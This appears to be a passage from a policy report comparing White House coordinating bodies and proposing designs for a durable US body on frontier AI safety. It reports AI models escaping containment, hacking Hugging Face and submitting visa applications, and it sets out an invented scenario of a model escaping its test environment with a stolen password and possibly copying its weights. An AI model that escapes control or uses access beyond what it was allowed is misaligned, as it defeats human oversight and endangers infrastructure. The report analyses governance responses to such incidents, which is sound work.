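George W. Bush and Barack Obama coordinated space policy in much the same way, with a director on the NSC staff and several levels of committees. Obama kept Bush's director for nearly two years. Bush's general space policy took three years to write, while Obama's came out within 18 months, according to Vedda. The process and the official in charge had hardly changed, so the president's priorities are a plausible explanation for the difference. But Obama's staff could start from Bush's text, and they were not always fast. They took until November 2013 to finish a policy on space transportation and never finished one on commercial satellite imagery.

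A president can care about a subject without wanting a particular body to handle it. Eisenhower cared about space and took it to the National Security Council. Johnson had fought for the space council as a senator but hardly used it as president. Trump wanted a Moon landing in both terms and had the same statute in both, but he used the council only in the first.

This makes presidential interest hard to test. If interest means that the president wants to work through the body, then using it to explain why the body steered agencies nearly restates the result. A fairer test would use something the president said beforehand. George H. W. Bush and Obama both promised a space council during their campaigns, as did Trump's advisers in 2016, and only Obama did not set one up. Campaign promises were therefore a reasonable guide, although three is a very small sample.

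The vice president may also matter. John Logsdon argued in The Space Review that a strong vice president who wanted to lead on space might overcome resistance from the agencies, and that without one the NSC staff would do better. He told Leonard David, for *Playing the Space Trump Card*, that separate space councils had not proved superior.

Czars usually have little besides access to the president, so they come closest to testing the effect of access alone. In *The Policy Czar Debate*, Vaughn and Villalobos (2012) found that Obama's czars had produced "as many stories of success" as of frustration, but concluded that the political and organisational drawbacks had outweighed the benefits. Their later book, *Czars in the White House*, compares cases from the energy czar of the 1970s to Obama's czars.

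In 2014 Vaughn drew on 40 years of such appointments to name four conditions for success: a clear role, access to the president, expertise, and time to analyse the problem before acting. Nixon gave William Simon a clear role and strong backing in the 1973 energy crisis. Clinton's three AIDS czars had an unclear role and little of his attention. Jerome Jaffe knew as much about illegal drugs as almost anyone, but faltered as the head of Nixon's drug office because he lacked administrative experience.

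John Koskinen met these conditions about as well as anyone in the table. His job was clearly defined, he reported to Clinton, he knew how agencies worked, and he had almost two years before the deadline. David Sacks had access and knew the industry, but the limits of his role were never very clear. The conditions are sensible, though they come from cases whose outcomes were already known. It would help to know how many czars met all four and failed anyway.

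### What a statute protects

The 1988 space council law has been in force under seven presidencies, counting Trump's terms separately, and the council was active in three of them. The law made it easier for Trump to revive the council in 2017, but did not make any president use it.

Clinton's choices in 1993 are even stronger evidence that a statute does not keep a body working. He left the statutory space council without staff and created the National Science and Technology Council by executive order. The new council issued the GPS policy and has survived five changes of president. Executive orders don't guarantee that a body will last either, since Biden's AI Council, which was created by one, lasted less than 15 months.

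Statutes look more useful in studies of larger numbers of agencies. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) used the government's official manual to follow 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of the period, 251 had closed (59 per cent, not the 62 per cent given in the article, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* noted). After Lewis adjusted for war, unemployment, agency size and other factors, an agency created by statute was about half as likely to close in a given year as one created by executive action. An agency was about 67 per cent more likely to close in any year when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created.

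Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated that creating an agency by statute raised its chance of lasting 50 years by 20 to 30 percentage points. The median agency lasted only ten years. Fixed terms for leaders and rules requiring members from both parties also helped agencies last. Lewis argues that agencies designed this way stay closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close them.

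Applying this to White House councils raises two problems. Lewis left out purely advisory bodies, which would exclude the space councils and probably several others in the table. He also counted an agency as surviving until someone formally ended it or changed it beyond recognition. By that measure, the space council would have survived from 1993 to 2017, even though it had no staff in those years.

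The protections that Lewis studied also work by limiting the president's control. That may suit a regulator, but a coordinator with no legal power over agencies needs them to believe that it speaks for the president. If these protections made the coordinator harder to close, they could also make agencies more likely to ignore it.

Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, tested Lewis's argument on 63 organisations that Franklin Roosevelt's government created between 1933 and 1936. Sixteen still existed in 2007. The organisations created by law had lasted an average of 37 years, compared with 23 for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant after the study adjusted for other factors. Only eight of the 63 were created by executive or departmental order, so there may have been too few to detect an effect.

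The study's results on closeness to the president are intriguing but shaky. In one model, closeness protected an organisation from closure for about four and a half years and then made closure more likely. A cruder measure of closeness gave the opposite result. The study also found that 83 per cent of the closures happened while Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress, so most of these organisations lost the support of the party that had created them. Johnson's neglect of his own space council fits that pattern.

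*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that an agency's risk of being closed does not simply fall as it gets older, and argues that politicians need time to learn about an agency before they decide to close it. The paper also found that closures are less common when the deficit is high, because closing an agency costs money.

A body's survival is weak evidence of its quality. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of closure. Britain has a different system of government, but these findings are a reason not to treat the end of Biden's AI Council, or the emptying of the pandemic office, as proof that either had done badly.

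Zegart argues in *Flawed by Design* that the NSC, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA all began with serious flaws, and that only the NSC overcame them early. Several presidents used loopholes in the National Security Act of 1947 to reinvent the NSC staff, which is how the staff gained its influence.

Presidents have considerable freedom over how the National Security Council is staffed and run. *The Irony of 'White House Warriors'* recounts that Jimmy Carter's transition team considered abolishing the council and shrinking its staff, but Carter then chose the forceful Zbigniew Brzezinski to run it. Trump cut the staff in 2025. The National Space Council law also leaves matters such as membership to the president. According to *A Second Trump National Space Council Would Be Busy*, Congress wrote it that way because Reagan had vetoed an earlier version that set out in detail how the council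 should be organised.

A loose law leaves a president equally free to build a strong body or to neglect it.

### Budget review

The GPS policy and the chip controls had the largest effects of any decisions in the table, and neither came from a body that controlled agencies' budgets. A body can therefore steer agencies without controlling their budgets.

It is less clear whether a formal say on budgets helps. Pence's and Harris's space councils operated under the same statute, but only Harris's had one. *Space Council Gets Not Only More Members, But Expanded Authority* described this as a new power to recommend spending on the president's space priorities. Yet Pence's council produced more decisions that changed what agencies did. Biden's order, as published by govinfo, required Harris's council to meet at least once a year, but it did not meet in 2024.

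The two councils worked under the same statute, but their circumstances differed in most other ways. Pence had a president who wanted quick, visible results in space, and he got an early start on regulations that were ready for change. Harris inherited the subjects that were left, including the supervision of new space activities, which needed an act of Congress. Her council might have done even worse without its budget role.

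The National Cyber Director's right to review agencies' budget requests has had little visible effect, and OSTP's priorities have not reliably protected programmes from proposed cuts.

OMB has its own powers. It cut NASA's 1991 request for Bush's Moon and Mars plan by more than half, and it controlled the emergency money for Y2K repairs. An adviser can use those powers indirectly with OMB's support, but otherwise needs the president to take a side. Marcia Smith, the editor of SpacePolicyOnline, told David that a space council is useful if the president will back it up when OMB and others "balk at its recommendations", and otherwise wastes resources.

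### A goal and a deadline

The Y2K council had the clearest goal and the firmest deadline in the table, and agencies finished nearly all the work on time. It also had a capable chair and emergency funds, Congress publicly graded the agencies, and managers were afraid of the problem. Any of these might have been enough to get agencies to act.

OSTP's rules on synthetic DNA offer a better comparison. The office met Biden's deadline for the first version almost exactly, but missed Trump's deadline for a replacement by 15 months. The replacement was more demanding, and the White House had lost its senior biosecurity official in the meantime. But presidents set both deadlines, so a presidential deadline alone doesn't ensure that the work is done on time.

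Distant goals had even less effect. George H. W. Bush wanted Americans on Mars by 2019, and Pence's council wanted them on the Moon by 2024. Neither deadline persuaded Congress to provide the money or sped up the engineering. The chip controls changed Commerce's behaviour without any comparable deadline.

Y2K was different because nobody in government could move the deadline, and everyone would have seen the failures if agencies had missed it. A deadline that a president sets can slip without the public noticing, and this has often happened.

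Giving a body an end date may not work reliably either. Eleven of the organisations Boin and colleagues studied had a clause limiting their lives, but the researchers found no significant link between such a clause and how long an organisation lasted. Koskinen's council did close soon after its work was done. The Super Intelligence Force has a date for its recommendations, but Trump could keep it going or let it drift.

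### Help from someone with legal power

None of the four explanations accounts very well for the strongest decisions. In each of those decisions, the White House body worked with a department that could put it into effect. Commerce had the power to license chip exports, and the Pentagon ran the GPS satellites. Commerce was also the first agency to sign internet routing records.

The failures often lacked such a partner. Bush's Mars plan needed money from Congress, which had not been consulted. The cyber director could collect complaints about conflicting regulations but could not make independent regulators change their rules.

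This pattern is plausible, but it comes from the same eight cases, so they can't be used to test it. When an agency was already willing to cooperate, it is again hard to tell whether the White House steered it. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a recent article on joint policymaking, cites research finding that the average law gives authority to almost three executive agencies. It also reports that most policymaking between agencies is voluntary, not formally required by Congress or the president. Agencies would therefore coordinate a fair amount even if the White House had no councils.

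Freeman and Rossi recommend tools such as duties to consult, formal agreements and joint rules. They do not think merging agencies would solve the problem. They make a legal argument and do not measure how often each tool worked. In a response, Biber (2012) agreed that the subject deserved attention, but thought governments would always have to choose between combining decisions and dividing them.

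Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, is warier of coordination that Congress writes into law. Shah argues that it can blur who is accountable and make ordinary executive agencies more like independent commissions, which are harder for a president to direct. Shah would have the president oversee such arrangements or, better, take part from the start. This view conflicts with the argument for binding agencies by statute, and the eight cases do little to resolve the disagreement because most of these bodies had few legal powers.

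### How little eight cases can prove

If each of the four explanations were either present or absent in a case, there would be 16 possible combinations, and eight cases could cover at most half of them. The advantages these explanations describe also tend to occur together.

The cases are not independent either. Three are space councils, and some people appear in more than one case. Mark Albrecht ran the second space council and helped plan the third. Michael Kratsios worked on AI at OSTP in Trump's first term and now runs the office. The sample also consists of prominent bodies that left good records. It omits disputes that agencies settled by telephone and councils so weak that nobody wrote about them.

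Trump's two terms provide the cleanest comparison because the president and the space council statute were the same. But by the second term, the vice president had changed, most of the easy regulatory reforms were finished, and SpaceX's lobbyist had reportedly argued against keeping the council. The cyber and pandemic offices in 2025 also had statutes and the same president, but too much else about them differed for a close comparison.

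Eight cases are enough to show that a statute does not guarantee a working staff and that a body can steer agencies without a budget lever. They cannot show how much a statute or a budget lever improves a body's chances of steering.

### Three kinds of capture

The clearest example of capture by an agency came in the second space council's first months, when it let NASA write the Moon and Mars study that the council was supposed to judge.

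NASA's leaders would reject the charge, since they thought the council was trying to take over their agency. Both complaints have some merit, because NASA controlled the planning until November 1989 and the council pushed NASA much harder from then on.

The worry is that a White House faction could capture the Super Intelligence Force, because Emil Michael, who is wary of new AI rules, is designing its incident-reporting system. Scott Kupor disputes that the force is divided, and the only sign of capture so far is an arrangement that could favour one side. Under Reagan, NSC staff secretly sold arms to Iran, which was a much clearer case of a few officials using a White House body for their own policy, although it had little to do with technology.

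David Sacks is the most disputed case, and the dispute is about industry capture. His technology investments were a good reason for suspicion, but he denied any conflict of interest, and nobody has shown that the investments changed a decision.

Sacks has in turn accused Anthropic of seeking capture through regulation. Either charge needs more than evidence of who gains, such as a decision that departed from the president's stated policy and that the company had asked for in private.

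That evidence is harder to find for an industry than for an agency. When NASA took over the planning in 1989, the budget director was on the council and could see it happening. Consumers and small AI companies have no seat on the force and may never learn which options it dropped.

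## Designing a durable coordinating body for frontier AI safety

In August 2026, senators asked the Trump administration which agencies and officials decide whether a company may release, export or keep running an AI model. Their letter (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026) mentions the Commerce Department, its testing centre CAISI, the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA, among others.

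The senators had reason to be unsure, because Trump had signed an order on June 2 whose text, as the Center for American Progress points out, precluded its use as authority for mandatory licensing, and on June 12 Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Four House members from both parties then asked Commerce to explain its legal authority and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

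A durable coordinating body would have to establish who makes decisions, in a way that lasts under the next president. The right design depends on the work the body coordinates.

### Five tasks

Frontier AI safety involves at least five tasks that no agency can do alone. One is protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies them has the model.

| Task | What a permanent technical agency does | What needs White House authority |
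|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Runs the tests and keeps the results | Getting intelligence and nuclear agencies to share what they know |
| Receiving incident reports | Takes reports at any hour and looks for patterns | Deciding whether investigators may use them against the company |
| Protecting model weights | Sets security standards and checks them | Making spy agencies warn companies about thieves |
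| Responding to emergencies | Works out what the model did and could do next | Settling disputes between departments within hours |
| Dealing with other governments | Shares test methods with foreign counterparts | Making commitments, and weighing AI against other interests |

Most of the daily work belongs in the technical agency. Testers need records of older models to notice that a new one is different, and an incident desk needs experienced people who can tell a serious report from a trivial one. White House offices lose most of their staff when the presidency changes hands, so they are a bad place to keep those records or people.

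White House authority is necessary when departments disagree. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI within six months, based on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards. The idea is sensible, but the Pentagon might want to use a model that the health agencies consider too dangerous, and none of these agencies can overrule the others.

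### The 2021 technology council proposal

The best-known plan for a White House body on AI came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress formed in 2018 and Eric Schmidt chaired. Early in 2020 the commission wanted a steering committee run by senior defence and intelligence officials. By October, in its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020), it wanted a technology council led from the White House. The council would fill gaps between the NSC, OSTP and other White House offices, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report, Keeps Recommendation For White House Leadership*.

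NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* (2021) reprints a draft executive order from the commission's final report. Under the order, the vice president would chair a Technology Competitiveness Council with 15 other named members, including the secretaries of state, defence and commerce and the budget director. A new Assistant to the President would run its staff. The council would write a national technology strategy every year and "synchronize budgets" with it, in consultation with OMB.

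This was essentially a space council for all of technology. As in George H. W. Bush's 1989 order, the council was not to interfere with existing lines of authority. Agencies would have had to cooperate with it, but only within the law and their own budgets.

No president signed the draft. Biden spread the work among a deputy national security adviser, OSTP and, from 2023, the AI Council under his deputy chief of staff. Trump gave AI planning to individual advisers in January 2025. The draft also relied on a deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, a post that existed under Biden, to connect its proposed council with the NSC. Trump appointed no one at that rank.

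The technology council proposal probably suffered because none of the commissioners was a sitting member of Congress. Legislators on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had sponsored the bill for a National Cyber Director. The council's purpose was also less obvious than the cyber director's. The director would deal with attacks that were already happening, while the council would help the United States compete, which most of the council's members believed they were already doing.

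### Proposals since 2025

Later proposals have mostly put the main responsibility in the Commerce Department. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposed making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, with enough money for the job. OSTP and the NSC would run a working group to coordinate the other agencies and report regularly to Congress. The government would prepare plans for particular emergencies, rehearse them with companies and review what went wrong after each real incident.

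Egan and colleagues also wanted OSTP and CAISI to plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary cooperation failed. The improvised export controls of June 2026 suggest that no such plan was ready. Their weakest idea is shared leadership, because the NSC was short of staff when they wrote, and two White House offices with equal status need someone above them to settle their disputes.

Congress has considered putting an AI safety office in Commerce since at least 2024, when the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* proposed an AI Safety Review Office there. That bill expired when that Congress ended. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The committee's text would give the commerce secretary 60 days to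 establish the centre.

Three broader bills would give Commerce power over developers:

| Bill | Who examines models | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Independent organisations that Commerce licenses | Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before release |
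| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) judged the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the emergency power would start almost at once. In early December, it was the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, were still asking for comments on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

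The FRONTIER Act also began with sponsors from both parties. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to House committees. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

These bills mainly concern the government's power over companies, which is a separate problem from getting departments to agree. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes in detail how a developer can challenge an order from Commerce, but gives no procedure for resolving a disagreement between Commerce and the Pentagon.

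### Four designs

A president and Congress could organise the coordination in four main ways.

| Design | Who creates it | Closest precedent | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential task force | The president | Y2K council, Super Intelligence Force | Starts quickly, close to the president | May close before the problem ends |
| Unit in the NSC staff | The president | The team behind the 2022 chip controls | Can summon the Pentagon and spy agencies | Wars take up its time |
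| Statutory White House office | Congress | National Cyber Director | Its own money, staff and confirmed head | Cannot make agencies comply |
| Lead agency with a small White House office | Congress and the president | Commerce and the NSC staff on chips | Keeps expertise and legal powers together | Other departments may ignore the lead agency |

The designs can be combined. For example, a lead agency could work with an NSC unit, and a task force could operate while Congress wrote a law. The differences between the designs are easier to see in an emergency, when there is no time to invent a procedure.

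### An invented incident

Incidents have already shown how unclear the procedure is. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the White House monitored the incident, Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*. Lawmakers called the administration's approach "ad-hoc", according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. Mehta (2026) concluded in *Out of Bounds* that the incident had exposed deep flaws in both the regulatory structures and the companies' security.

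In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its test model had submitted visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force said that reporting such incidents was "not optional". But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) noted in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to report.

The following example is invented. It is set in March 2029, two months into a new presidency, because a durable body has to keep working when the president changes.

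Suppose a developer finds on a Friday evening that a model left its test environment the night before. The model used a stolen password to rent a cloud company's computers in Virginia and Ireland, then connected from them to a firm that maintains software for power plants. The developer has stopped its own copy and the cloud company has shut down the rented machines, but neither can rule out that the model copied its weights elsewhere. The Pentagon uses an earlier version of the model to plan supply flights. Commerce wants every version switched off until testers understand how the model escaped, and the Pentagon refuses.

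Suppose agencies still have only the powers they had in December 2026. The FBI can investigate and get warrants. CISA can tell civilian agencies to disconnect affected systems. Commerce can try export controls again, but these are a clumsy way to stop a model running inside the United States. The president can order the Pentagon to stop using the earlier version, but no agency has a clear power to make the developer switch it off.

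**Under a presidential task force**, the result depends on whether the task force still exists. If it does, the developer calls its chair on Friday night. The chair can have the defence and commerce secretaries on the phone by midnight and the president's decision on Saturday morning. That is probably faster than under any other design. The chair can't give the developer a legal order but can make it very uncomfortable to refuse.

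If the previous president's task force closed in January, the developer's contacts there have left, so it calls the FBI and its usual contact at CAISI. The power plant firm reports to CISA on Saturday, and for several hours nobody realises that the reports concern the same model. The new chief of staff finds out that evening and puts an aide in charge, who spends Sunday learning who is responsible for what. The dispute with the Pentagon reaches the president on Monday, near the end of the 72 hours, with little technical advice.

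**Under an NSC unit**, the FBI alerts the White House Situation Room on Friday night, and the unit's director calls a secure meeting for early Saturday. The Pentagon, NSA and State Department attend because they are used to such meetings. State contacts the Irish government that day. Deputies discuss the earlier version on Saturday afternoon, and cabinet members discuss it on Sunday. If they still disagree, the president decides that night.

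This is a good procedure for a dispute between departments, but the people who know most about the model may not be at the meeting. If nobody thinks to invite CAISI's testers, the NSA and the Pentagon will provide most of the technical advice. The Pentagon would then help judge the risk of a model it wants to keep using. A military crisis on the same weekend would slow everything down.

**Under a statutory office**, the developer knows whom to call because the office already existed under the previous president. The office's duty officer tells CISA, the FBI and CAISI within an hour. By Saturday morning, its staff have an agreed account of the incident and a plan they wrote in advance.

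The dispute goes less well. The Senate hasn't confirmed the new director, so an acting director asks the Pentagon to suspend the earlier version. The Pentagon sends a mid-level official, who refuses. The acting director can't order the Pentagon to do anything, and spends Saturday afternoon trying to get the chief of staff's attention. The National Cyber Director may also claim the lead, since the model broke into computers. The decision probably comes on Sunday.

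**Under a lead agency with a small White House office**, the developer reports to CAISI, which tested the model weeks earlier. CAISI staff start trying to reproduce the escape on Friday night, and by Saturday afternoon they can tell the Pentagon whether the earlier version can do the same thing. If it can't, the Pentagon has a good reason to keep using it and Commerce has less reason to object, so the dispute may end there. If the dispute continues, the White House office, perhaps five people whose head has direct access to the chief of staff, takes it to the president that evening.

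The White House office is the weak point. If the new president has left it empty, the commerce secretary has to argue alone against the defence secretary and will probably lose, though the testing and the incident desk still work.

Under any of these designs, a law like the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report the escape even if it had harmed nobody. *The FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, counts loss of control as a "critical safety incident." But *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill gives developers 72 hours to report, so a company that used all of that time would report only when this example ends.

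The bill sets a stricter standard for an emergency order. Commerce would have to find a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The connection to the power plant firm might meet that standard, but lawyers could spend much of Saturday arguing about it. A provisional order could last 45 days. It would bind the developer, so the Pentagon might still be able to run a copy on its own computers.

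The SAFE AI Act would help most in the first hours after the escape, because government evaluators inside the company could learn of it as soon as the company's staff did.

In all of these versions, only the president can settle the argument with the Pentagon. The lead agency is the best general choice because it gives the president better information and keeps doing useful work when the White House isn't paying attention. The task force is faster when it exists, and an NSC unit is better at reaching the Pentagon and foreign governments. A president could reasonably put the small office inside the NSC staff, as long as its head did not have to work on wars.

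The best argument against this choice is that Commerce promotes exports as well as controlling them, and the government now has a financial interest in some AI chip sales to China. CAISI may also be too weak for the role. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, written after two senior figures left CAISI in 2026, describes the centre as short of resources and talent. These are reasons to strengthen the lead agency before relying on it. A new White House office would need to hire the same scarce experts, and they would be less likely to stay there.

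### What Congress can secure

Congress can require **Senate confirmation**. The FRONTIER Act's July text would assign nearly all its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. Every other under secretary in the department needs confirmation, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Confirmation would give the official more standing with other departments, but it would also lead to vacancies like the one in the invented incident.

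Money is just as important. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an earlier draft of the same legislation, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the usual civil service rates. The July bill dropped both provisions, although it gave the new office 180 days to write several complicated regulations. Even if a bill authorises funding, Congress has to appropriate the money separately and OMB controls its release.

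Congress can also demand **reports**. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would receive every emergency order and a twice-yearly report on how the emergency power was used. A report can't force a president to act, but committees can use it to question the officials responsible. That works better with a Commerce official, who has to testify, than with an NSC official, who usually doesn't.

Congress could probably help most by writing agencies' duties into law. For example, it could require the NSA and the Energy Department to help CAISI build classified tests, or require the Pentagon to answer a safety warning in writing within a day. These duties would remain even if a president dissolved the coordinating body. Biden's 2024 memorandum tried something similar by presidential instruction, so his successor could decide whether to keep it.

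Congress can't make a president care about a coordinating body, and the pandemic office ended up almost empty even though it had a statute. But a law can determine what happens when the president does nothing. For example, it could make a Commerce safety order apply to other departments after 48 hours unless the president personally lifted it. The Pentagon could then no longer avoid the order by waiting. A president who agreed with the Pentagon could still lift the order or tell the commerce secretary to withdraw it, as an elected president should be able to do, but Congress could find out who had made the decision.

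### The case against durability

A permanent structure may be designed for the wrong risk. If Congress had put the 2021 technology council into law, the government would now have a large body for competing with China. The draft order listed nine elements that the council's yearly strategy had to contain, including supply chains and talent, but it did not mention a model escaping from a test. That omission is understandable, since the commissioners were writing before anyone had a model that could do this.

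The bills of 2026 could age just as badly. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that Commerce could raise but not lower. If developers learned to train dangerous models with a tenth of that computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it. The sponsors presumably wanted to protect small companies from an ambitious regulator, which is a fair aim, but they assumed that the risk would stay with the largest training runs.

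A White House office built to resist a president could also be undemocratic, since voters may have elected that president because they wanted a different AI policy. The president would probably go around the office anyway, as Eisenhower did with the space council. Presidents also need advisers they trust, and they organise their time so differently that George W. Bush and Trump could hardly have used the same staff system.

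This objection is strong for the White House part of the design but much weaker for the technical part. A new president has little democratic reason to want fewer records of past incidents or less experienced testers. Congress could therefore make the testing centre, the incident desk and the agencies' duties permanent, and let each president choose how to run the small White House office. A review every three or four years could revise thresholds and definitions that no longer fit.

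Under that division, a president who dislikes AI regulation could leave the White House office empty. The government would then handle emergencies roughly as it would with an expired task force, though with better technical advice. There may be no way to prevent this that is also fair to an elected president.

### Conflict-of-interest rules

The commission that proposed the technology council had close ties to the industry. Its members included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Two of them, Andrew Moore and Eric Horvitz, abstained from two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts of interest, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*.

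Recusal is the simplest safeguard, but it removes people from the subjects they may know best. It can also fail in an emergency. If the head of the White House office in the hypothetical incident had recently worked for the developer, the government would need someone else to take over on a Friday night. Any office of five people should have a named deputy who doesn't share the head's conflict of interest.

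Stricter conflict-of-interest rules would require officials to sell their shares in AI companies, ban waivers for whoever leads the coordination, and make staff wait a year or two before working for a company they had overseen. They would have prohibited an arrangement like David Sacks's. They would also put off some good candidates, because shares in private companies are hard to sell and most people who understand frontier models have worked for the few companies that build them. Higher pay would help with recruitment, which is another reason to restore the hiring provisions that the FRONTIER Act dropped.

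The rules should cover outside examiners too. The FRONTIER Act would have the largest developers hire the organisations that assess them, so an examiner might go easy on a client to keep the contract. The bill tries to prevent this with licences, conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly GAO report on whether the examiners are still independent. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has already told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026. With so little time, companies will probably choose auditors they know.

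Ethics rules for officials don't stop a company from helping to write the law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous models harder to stop. Companies are entitled to propose laws, and they often know where a draft won't work. Lawmakers can at least publish the drafts they receive, so that others can see who proposed what.

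Capture would be especially harmful under a strong lead agency. The FRONTIER Act makes Commerce's emergency order the only way a federal official can restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That protects developers from getting different orders from several agencies, but it also means a commerce secretary who was too close to a developer could block action by the whole government unless the president stepped in. Requiring the secretary to give Congress written reasons for rejecting an examiner's warning would be a modest protection and would add little burden.
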